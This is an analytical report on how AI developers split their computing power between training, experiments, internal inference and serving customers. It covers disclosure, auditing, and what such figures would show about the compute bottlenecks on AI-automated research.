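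A rival could learn from the EU form how efficiently a developer uses its chips. If the developer in the example reported 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 210,000 H100-days for pretraining, anyone could calculate an MFU of 40%. A rival that achieved 25% on similar hardware would know that a large improvement was possible, and might search the developer's papers for the methods or try to hire its engineers.

How a developer divides compute between jobs would reveal more about its strategy. If reinforcement learning grew from 10% to 40% of its R&D compute within a year, rivals would have good reason to think the method was working. A sudden fall in large jobs could reveal that a major run had failed or that the next one was late. Denain and Wu argue that followers save money by learning what works, and this kind of information could spare them experiments.

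Some developers, including Reflection, Microsoft AI and the Allen Institute, have nevertheless published a lot of this information, which suggests that disclosure is not always ruinous. Their example is weaker evidence about the leading companies, which have more to lose and less need to attract attention with detailed reports.

### The arguments for disclosure

Researchers want more disclosure for different reasons. Morrison and colleagues want developers to report the environmental cost of the whole development process. Chan and colleagues, who study how far AI is taking over AI research, want governments to be able to track how developers distribute their compute. They take the commercial objection seriously, so they recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly with industry-wide totals, instead of full publication. They think companies can track the distribution fairly easily,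 which weakens any objection that collecting the data would be too much work.

A regulatory argument also follows from how the EU counts compute. The European Commission describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. One reason is that research can make training more efficient. Suppose the developer in the example doubles the compute it uses for experiments and finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Its total R&D compute rises, but the model's official count drops to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the developer no longer has to notify the Commission on the basis of compute. The Commission can still designate the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but it would have to learn about them another way.

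Regulators could use the division of computing power to see whether developers were relying more on research and less on large final runs, which would make a threshold based on single models less useful. An annual figure would be enough to show this shift, and it would reveal much less to rivals than the chip-days and FLOP of each model, which EU regulators can already request. Regulators would still have to test individual models to find out whether they were dangerous.

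## How could developers report the division, and how could it be checked?

Chan and colleagues made the most concrete proposal for reporting how developers divide their compute, as one of 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research. Metric 12 is the number of FLOP a developer uses for each of seven purposes: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. It ignores job size, so 10²⁵ FLOP of experiments would be reported the same way whether they came from three huge jobs or 30,000 small ones. Developers could add job sizes with little extra work, because schedulers already record them.

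### Metric 12 and its companion

The measure is meant to detect a shift of compute toward internal inference, which should happen if AI agents take over research tasks. A growing company might use more compute for everything, so Chan and colleagues would compare internal inference with external deployment. Growth is a likely explanation if both double, but automation is a better one if only internal inference does.

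They rate the measure's feasibility as moderate to high. Frontier companies probably track their compute closely to control costs, and pre-training needs months of planning and reserved hardware. The main work would be sorting jobs into categories. Alibaba already does part of this by having users state what each job is for.

Chan and colleagues rate the measure as highly sensitive, because rivals could learn from it both how much compute a developer has and how productively it uses it. They therefore want governments to collect the figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Totals protect companies less when only a few report. If three developers report and the government publishes the sum, each can subtract its own figure and learn what the other two use together. If one of those two is known to be small, the remainder is a good estimate of the larger one's figure.

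The measure has other limits. An efficiency breakthrough could shrink a category even if the company does as much of that work as before, and investor pressure can shift compute between research and serving customers. Companies may also classify the same work differently. For example, synthetic data generation is not among the seven categories. One developer might report it as internal inference, since a finished model writes the data, while another might count it under the training stage that uses the data. The first would then appear to have automated more of its research.

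A companion measure, Metric 13, is the share of R&D spending that goes to compute:

Capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Chan and colleagues consider the capital share easy to calculate and only moderately sensitive, but it is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on R&D compute and $2 billion on salaries and other R&D costs, so its capital share is 75%. The share rises to 80% if the developer spends another $2 billion on agents that do research, if it spends that $2 billion on one more training run instead, or if chip prices go up by a third. Metric 12 would help tell these cases apart, because internal inference grows only in the first case and the price rise doesn't change any FLOP figure.

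### A specimen report

A table that breaks down computing use by both purpose and job size would cover all the main questions about the division except which models the developer will release. The invented example below is for a 90-day quarter and a fleet equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Amounts are in millions of H100-equivalent hours, and job sizes are grouped by number of H100-equivalents. Data generation has its own row.

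| Purpose | Under 100 | 100–999 | 1,000–9,999 | 10,000 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0 | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Mid-training | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Post-training | 1 | 3 | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Experiments | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Data generation | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Internal inference | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| External deployment | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
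| All jobs | 84 | 23 | 37 | 36 | 180 |
| Idle | | | | | 24 |
| Out of service | | | | | 12 |
| Whole fleet | | | | | 216 |

If all the internal inference supports research, R&D compute is 130 million hours. Jobs using at least 1,000 H100-equivalents took 56% of that, and jobs using at least 10,000 took 28%. Readers who want the total to include compute used to serve customers can calculate shares of 41% and 20% from the same table.

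If a developer published only the row and column totals, readers could not tell whether the largest jobs were pre-training. Those jobs used 36 million hours. Post-training and experiments together used 50 million hours, so the largest jobs could have consisted entirely of that work.

The developer has to wait to report the final-run share, because it depends on which models are released. All 36 million hours in the top band come from one run, which used 25,000 H100-equivalents for 60 days. When the quarter ends, the managers may not yet have decided whether to release the model. The run adds 28 percentage points to the quarter's final-run share if they release it and nothing if they abandon it. The developer could therefore publish a revised table a year later with an extra column for models it has released since.

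The developer would need an average model FLOP utilisation (MFU) for each row to convert chip-hours into the FLOP that Metric 12 requires. If pre-training averaged 35% and experiments 20%, pre-training took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and experiments 2.1 × 10²⁵. Pre-training used only a third more chip-hours than experiments but performed more than twice as many operations.

The developer would give the full table to a regulator or an auditor. It could publish only percentages of R&D compute, without the size of its fleet, which would remove half of what Chan and colleagues consider sensitive. Rivals could still see which work the developer was prioritizing, though a year's delay would make that less useful to them.

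### Counting rules

Two developers with identical fleets could fill in this table very differently unless they followed the same rules on restarts, linked jobs, idle chips and mixed hardware.

The simplest way to handle restarts is to give each training run an identifier that every later job in the run carries, including jobs on other clusters. The developer could then place each chip-hour in the band for the number of chips the run held during that hour. If a run uses 500 chips for five days and 12,000 for the next 20, this rule places 99% of its chip-hours in the top band. The run's average size is only 9,700 chips, so a rule based on the average would put the whole run in the band below. A rule based on the largest size would work here but fail for a run that used 12,000 chips for one day and 500 for a month, because more than half of its chip-hours would be counted in the wrong band.

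Jobs should count as one job if they run at the same time and depend on each other, as the generating and training pools do in reinforcement learning. The experiments in a sweep do not depend on each other, so each would be measured as its own job. A shared project label would still let the developer report the largest sweeps separately.

A chip-hour belongs to the job that reserved the chip, even if the chip spent the hour waiting. Chips that no job has reserved are idle, and broken chips or those in maintenance are out of service. If the table lists idle and out-of-service hours separately, a reader can calculate shares of the hours used, as Oak Ridge does, or of all the hours the fleet could have supplied. When chips serve customers by day and train models at night, each hour counts toward the chip's use at the time.

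A developer that uses several types of chip would have to publish its conversion factors, the number format they are based on, and the unconverted hours for each type. The factors affect which size band a job falls into, as well as the totals. At Epoch AI's rate of about 2.3 H100s per TPUv7, a job on 6,000 TPUv7s is equivalent to one on about 13,800 H100s and belongs in the top band.

### From job records to a report

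Scientific centres have had software for much of this work for over a decade. *Comprehensive, open-source resource usage measurement and analysis for HPC systems* (Browne, DeLeon and colleagues, 2014) describes one such system. A program called TACC_Stats reads hardware counters on every node at the start and end of each job and every ten minutes in between. The counters cover activity such as arithmetic operations, memory and network traffic, and the program tags each reading with the job's number. XDMoD, the analysis software that Simakov and colleagues later used to study XSEDE, combines these readings with the scheduler's records and can break down usage by job size, field of science or institution.

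XDMoD labels each XSEDE job with the field of science of the project it belongs to. Browne and colleagues note that an industrial centre could group users by project and department in the same way. An AI developer could label most of its jobs like this with almost no extra work, but the team that trains the next big model also runs experiments for it, and labelling by project would misclassify those experiments as pre-training. The developer could avoid this by having the scheduler refuse any job above, say, 100 chips unless the user states that job's purpose.

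The next step is to find out how busy the reserved chips were. *Efficiency*, a chapter of the manual for the XDMoD software, describes charts that compare what jobs reserved with what they used. For GPUs, the software averages the percentage of time the chips were active and weights it by GPU-hours, so a month-long job on many GPUs counts for far more than a short test on one. Ordinary users can see only their own jobs, while project leaders can see their group's and the centre's staff can see everyone's. An AI developer with similar software could give an auditor the same view as its own staff without opening it to the rest of the company.

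### Jobs without reliable labels

Some jobs will have no label, and labels can be wrong or misleading. Chan and colleagues suggest two automatic classifiers, one to tag jobs submitted to the cluster and the other to tag the logs of internal agents and chatbots. The second is necessary because a group of chips that serves a model to employees appears in the scheduler as one long job, whether the employees are debugging a training run or writing sales letters.

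Chan and colleagues do not test either classifier. *OmniPilot* could identify few inference jobs from scheduler records, but it deliberately left out users' scripts. Someone inside the company could read the scripts and would probably do much better.

Readings from hardware counters on the chips should usually show whether a job is generating text or training a model, because generation mainly strains a chip's memory and training mainly strains its arithmetic units. The readings are much less useful for establishing a job's purpose. A chip that is generating text might be serving a customer, testing a model, writing synthetic data or producing attempts for reinforcement learning. The readings also can't distinguish a final training run from an experiment of the same design. They are therefore better for catching a label that cannot be right, such as "pre-training" on a job that only generates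 text, than for supplying a missing one.

Any test of a classifier should measure its accuracy in chip-hours as well as in jobs. Suppose a developer has 10,000 unlabelled jobs that used 20 million chip-hours, and a classifier gets 99% of the jobs right. If one of the 100 mistakes is a job that ran on 6,000 chips for 20 days, that job puts 14% of the chip-hours in the wrong category. The developer could prevent such errors by having people check the largest jobs. Since large jobs take most of the GPU time on clusters like Meta's, these checks would cover most of the chip-hours.

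Errors that mostly go in one direction distort the totals. If a classifier labels 10% of the specimen's experiments as internal inference and 5% of its internal inference as experiments, the report will show 22 million hours of internal inference instead of 20 million, which is 10% too high for the category that is supposed to reveal automation. Analysts can correct the totals by estimating the error rates from a sample that people have labelled. They would have to estimate the rates again whenever the developer changed its classifier, or the change could look like a trend in how the developer uses its computing power.

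### Bills and electricity meters

An outsider can check the table's total without seeing individual jobs. A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents can supply 216 million H100-equivalent hours in 90 days, so all the rows, including those for idle and broken chips, must add up to that. Rental contracts and purchase records show how many chips there were. Spending is a weaker check, because prices vary widely between short-term and long-term contracts.

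Electricity use provides another check. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when a job is using it and 0.5 kilowatts when idle. The specimen's fleet should then have used about 264 gigawatt-hours in the quarter. If the meters showed 334 gigawatt-hours, the extra 70 would be enough to run jobs for another 50 million chip-hours, and the developer would have to explain the difference.

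Neither check is a strong test of how the developer divided the total. For Olmo 3, final training used only about 9% more energy per GPU-hour than development. If the same were true for the specimen, its developer could report 10 million GPU-hours of pre-training as experiments and change the expected electricity use by only about half a per cent. That is far too little to notice, so only job records can show such an error.

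### Who could do the checking?

A developer could let an auditor see its internal records, ask its cloud providers to confirm what they know, or leave outsiders to make estimates.

| | Auditor with internal access | Cloud provider's statement | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours | Yes | Yes, for the provider's own chips | Roughly |
| Job sizes | Yes | Only if the provider runs the scheduler | Only for a few well-known runs |
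| Purposes | Yes, by examining jobs | Rarely | Mainly for released models |
| Main weakness | The developer controls access | Covers part of the fleet | Wide error margins |

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. Whether it knows more depends on who runs the scheduler. If a developer rents whole servers and installs its own Slurm or Kubernetes, the provider's records may show only one long rental. If the developer submits jobs to a service the provider runs, such as Alibaba's PAI platform, the provider can see the size and duration of each job but not necessarily its purpose.

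Providers could formally confirm what their records show. This would be good evidence for a developer's total computing power, but large developers would need confirmations from several providers. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Some providers also develop models that compete with their customers' models, so customers have a reason not to show them more than necessary.

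Independent researchers can make estimates without anyone's permission, and Chan and colleagues name Metric 12 as a feasible place for them to start. Estimates based on spending can be accurate for totals, as Epoch AI's was for Anthropic in 2025, but they cannot show in detail how a developer uses its compute. The estimate of MiniMax's final-run share, for example, depends heavily on what one video model cost to train.

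### METR's access to Anthropic

The best recent example of an assessment by an outside organisation with internal access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably caused most of the acceleration.

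METR's data for the assessment included training compute figures "in many relevant domains", improvements in how well Anthropic used its chips, and spending on inference for AI agents over time, according to a summary quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also had benchmark scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

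These records overlap with several rows of the specimen table, but METR used them to answer a different question. Its main public findings on compute are conclusions rather than amounts. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

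Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that showing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

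Outside reviewers with private access can reach an independent verdict even when redactions leave the public with little of the evidence. METR drew on a private version of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

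Without the evidence, however, other researchers have to rely on assumptions. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up came from AI. He uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour, whether human or AI, and on R&D compute:

Progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli reasons that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to increase their compute in proportion. He infers that it did, in which case AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, rather than the 80% he takes from METR's report. METR's finding about training compute does not settle whether R&D compute rose in proportion, because R&D compute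 also includes experiments. Two years of tables like the specimen would show whether it did, although not how much the increase contributed to progress.

An auditor who checked only the division could publish more of the findings than METR did, because they would be a few percentages and a margin of error. The developer and the auditor could agree in advance which figures to publish, so that the developer could not redact an awkward one later.

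The auditor could check a sample of jobs instead of every job. Financial auditors often select invoices at random, with larger amounts more likely to be chosen, and the auditor could do the same with jobs by drawing chip-hours at random. In the specimen, the run on 25,000 H100-equivalents used 20% of the hours, so a sample of 400 chip-hours would be practically certain to include it. If the labels were right for 92% of the sample, the correctly labelled share of all chip-hours would probably be within three percentage points of that. The auditor must draw the sample from the scheduler's complete records, not from a list prepared by the developer, and must be able to ask the teams involved what each job was for.

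## What would the division tell forecasters?

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a developer uses from its electricity supply or its spending. To work out the size of its largest training run, they also need to know how much of the fleet that run gets, and they usually have to guess. The relation is:

Largest run = fleet × share given to the run × peak speed × MFU × time

Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to R&D. If each H100-equivalent has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and runs at a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 35%, half of this fleet could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

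| Run's share of the year's R&D compute | Size of the run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 159,000 (18% of R&D chips) |
| 10% | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 318,000 (37%) |
| 30% | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 954,000 (109%) |

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would use about 5% of the year's R&D compute in this example. The 30% run would be six times as large and would take about 110 days even if it used every R&D chip.

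The calculation assumes a constant fleet, but OpenAI's grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. If growth was smooth, the average was about 900,000, and 10% of that year's R&D compute would have been enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The one-half figure for R&D is a share of spending, which may differ from the share of chips. The calculation also uses the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same MFU could be twice as large.

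Uncertainty about the size of the fleet matters less than uncertainty about the share used for the run. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents would put a run using 10% of the fleet between 7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while raising the share from 10% to 30% would triple the run's compute.

### Growth in the fleet and growth in the largest run

If a developer's fleet of chips quadruples and the largest run keeps the same share, that run's computing power quadruples too. If its share halves, its computing power only doubles. A developer can also train a larger model without adding chips by giving one run a bigger share, until that run has the whole fleet.

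OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that this roughly matches the growth of the largest language-model runs, at four to five times a year. That would suggest that the largest runs take a fairly steady share of computing power, but there is little data on the leading companies' runs after early 2025. At OpenAI, the share seems to have fallen, since GPT-5 apparently took less training compute than GPT-4.5 while the company's total computing power was growing. This comparison covers only two models, however, and the next large run could reverse the decline.

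The division can also change within days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to higher-security research environments after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class work fell from about a quarter of the GPUs in the analysed jobs to about a tenth, while the total hardly changed.

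Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and warns that this contribution may end after 2027. If that third is measured on a logarithmic scale, growth of five times a year would slow to about 2.9 times a year without it. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips for each run.

The leading companies' fleets cannot grow faster than the world's supply forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% after five years. World supply may grow more slowly than that, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Once the leaders' share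 can no longer rise, the largest run can grow faster than world supply only if it lasts longer, uses its chips better or takes a bigger share of the fleet.

Forecasts of computing capacity are consistent with a wide range of possible models. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 11 times the capacity of the largest site of late 2025, enough for a run about 11 times as large or for about 11 times as many runs of the same size.

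### Do experiments limit AI-driven research?

AI agents could increase research labour much faster than developers can add chips. Some researchers expect a shortage of compute to limit the benefit, because they think developers must test new methods on models nearly as large as the final one. Others think small experiments are usually enough, or that better researchers can get more from each experiment.

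The disagreement affects how to count research compute. Suppose a developer plans a final run of 10²⁷ FLOP and has 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for experiments. It can run 20 experiments at a tenth of full scale, or 2,000 at a thousandth. The next year, the final run is four times as large, but the compute for experiments has only doubled. The developer can now run only ten experiments at a tenth of full scale, but 4,000 of last year's small ones. Its research capacity has halved if its experiments must grow in proportion to the final run, and doubled if they can stay the same size.

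Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They describe research effort with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

Research effort = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1. If it is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back research. If both have equal weight and labour grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, research effort grows 4.6-fold when σ is 2.58 and not at all when σ is zero.

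Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that compute and labour looked like substitutes. They then replaced K with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Because the models grew so fast, these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for them anyway, which suggests that labour could not replace them.

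| Data | σ for all research compute | σ for near-full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The formula does not allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu consider the results of their alternative tests similar to their main results. However, the 0.89 in the last row is just below 1, so even the measure that indicates substitution does not do so in every test.

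Forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an ever-faster rate, depend heavily on σ. Whitfill and Wu find that, with a fixed number of chips, an explosion is possible if σ is above 1 and the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have caused one, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

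The study's weakest data are on how companies divide their compute. Whitfill and Wu took training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models and assumed that research compute was a third of that amount for every company in every year. They took this ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for that year imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on final training runs.

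A constant error of this kind would not affect the estimate of σ, because the method relies on changes over time, but a change in the ratio would. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" in that case, because they in effect assumed that the number of near-full-scale experiments never changed. Yearly figures on how each company actually divides its computing power would replace that assumption with data.

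History also doesn't show whether large experiments sustained progress in algorithms or made little difference to it. That progress was fairly steady, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If OpenAI's fleet and largest runs grew at similar rates, the number of near-full-scale experiments it could run also stayed about the same, which leaves too little variation to measure their effect.

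Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that later paper, which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. It also cites estimates that better pretraining methods have cut the compute needed for frontier models by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with 1.5 for small models. If some improvements only help at large scale, small experiments won't reveal them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which also models AI progress, leaves out limits on experimental compute and acknowledges that such limits could hold back progress.

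Small experiments would be more useful if researchers could predict large-scale results from them. In Whitfill and Wu's model, such predictions would remove the bottleneck only if AI systems kept getting better at making them.

### What job sizes could show

The most useful job data would be each experiment's FLOP as a fraction of the FLOP of the final run it was meant to inform. Chip counts alone could mislead, because a one-day test on 10,000 chips uses far less compute than a two-month run on the same chips.

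The bottleneck view would gain support if most experimental compute went to tests above, say, a tenth of full scale, and if those tests grew in step with final runs. It would gain further support if progress slowed when a developer could run fewer of these tests. If most experiments stayed below 1% of full scale and progress continued as final runs grew, that would strengthen the case that small experiments are enough.

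Public examples differ in the scale of their experiments. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute relied mainly on small experiments, but both started from designs that others had already tested at larger scales. Microsoft AI, which was building a new development process, trained several versions of its base model on thousands of GPUs.

Job sizes also reflect how much compute developers chose to use, which may differ from how much they needed. A company with plenty of chips may run large tests because they are convenient. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though they expect this to be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, researchers and compute are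 complements.

### The division assumed in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, an influential scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research by the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, sets out how a leading company, modelled on OpenAI, would divide its compute:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
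| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls these figures a best guess and has more confidence in the forecast of total compute. That forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected the company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, close to the 900,000 implied by Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI.

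Dean's division looks less accurate. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on serving users in 2025, not 30%. For 2024, Dean assumed 4% for experiments, while Epoch AI concluded that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute. Part of this gap comes from different definitions. Dean's 40% for training can include models that OpenAI never released, while Epoch AI's figure for experiments covers almost all R&D outside final training runs, including synthetic data.

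Dean's own examples, however, would take about 22% of the time available on the 250,000 H100s that Dean assumes for 2024, not 40%. The examples are a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on the same number for two and a half months.

Dean also assigns all of the training share to one model at a time, which produces very large runs. The scenario's second model, Agent-1, takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and finishes training in February 2026. That is eight times the estimate for Grok 4, and would have needed about 42% of the R&D compute that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could provide in a year. A larger run may have happened without a public estimate, but a good forecast of the fleet does not guarantee a good forecast of the largest run.

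The late-2027 column depends on whether better ideas can substitute for experiments, which is disputed. Dean keeps the share for running AI researchers at 6% because the company would have plenty of research labour by then but too little compute for experiments. If ideas can replace experiments, the company would have reason to run more AI researchers.

### Internal inference as a signal

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not disclose the share itself, but it must have started at or below 1%, since no share can exceed 100%. Dean's figures for 2025 imply that over 4% of R&D compute went to running AI researchers, a somewhat broader category than internal coding inference.

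By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, where a workday is eight hours. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In October, Epoch AI found that researchers' spending on coding agents had been doubling roughly every month.

That pace cannot last long. If 2,000 researchers used an average of $2,000 a day each, the total would be about $1.5 billion a year, or 3% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Four more doublings would bring it to almost half. Customer prices overstate what inference costs OpenAI, but a lower cost would delay reaching that share by only a month or two.

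Cunningham and colleagues give a theoretical reason to track the share of R&D spending that goes to internal inference. A developer that minimises its costs will pay for more AI labour until another dollar spent on it adds no more to research than a dollar spent on people or experiments, so the share indicates how much research depends on AI labour. If the share is 20%, running 1% more AI researchers raises research effort by about 0.2%. A rising share would therefore be evidence that developers find AI labour more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share.

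Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive after a gain of about 16 points. That is a compounded increase of 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, but this is consistent with a figure below 15% because Anthropic's computing power was growing too.

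The same paper offers another way to estimate the effect of a one-point gain, which is to multiply internal inference's share of R&D spending by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. By that method, internal inference would have to make up at least half of R&D spending to reach the 15% threshold. The factor comes from older studies of different tasks, so the method is only a rough guide, but it shows why the share's level matters as well as its growth. A 100-fold rise from 0.01% to 1% would matter much less than a fivefold rise from 10% to 50%.

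Internal inference can also rise without a matching increase in research. Staff may give agents low-value tasks because the agents are easy to use, and sales and finance teams use them too. Monitoring the agents also takes compute. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI put this overhead at about 20% of the inference being monitored. At that rate, if OpenAI monitored all its internal inference, monitoring would take about a sixth of the compute used for both.

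The work that agents do can grow even if the share of computing power used to run them stays flat. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. If a developer's chips improved at the same rate, the same share of its computing power would support almost 80% more agent work than growth in computing power alone would suggest.

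To judge whether more internal inference leads to more research, forecasters would need to compare internal inference with research results. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. This is consistent with agents helping researchers do more, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew. It also did not publish the experiments' sizes. If the average experiment shrank, researchers could have run more experiments without using more compute. Chan and colleagues' Metric 12 would show whether total compute for experiments rose with internal inference, and job sizes would show whether the additional experiments were large or small.
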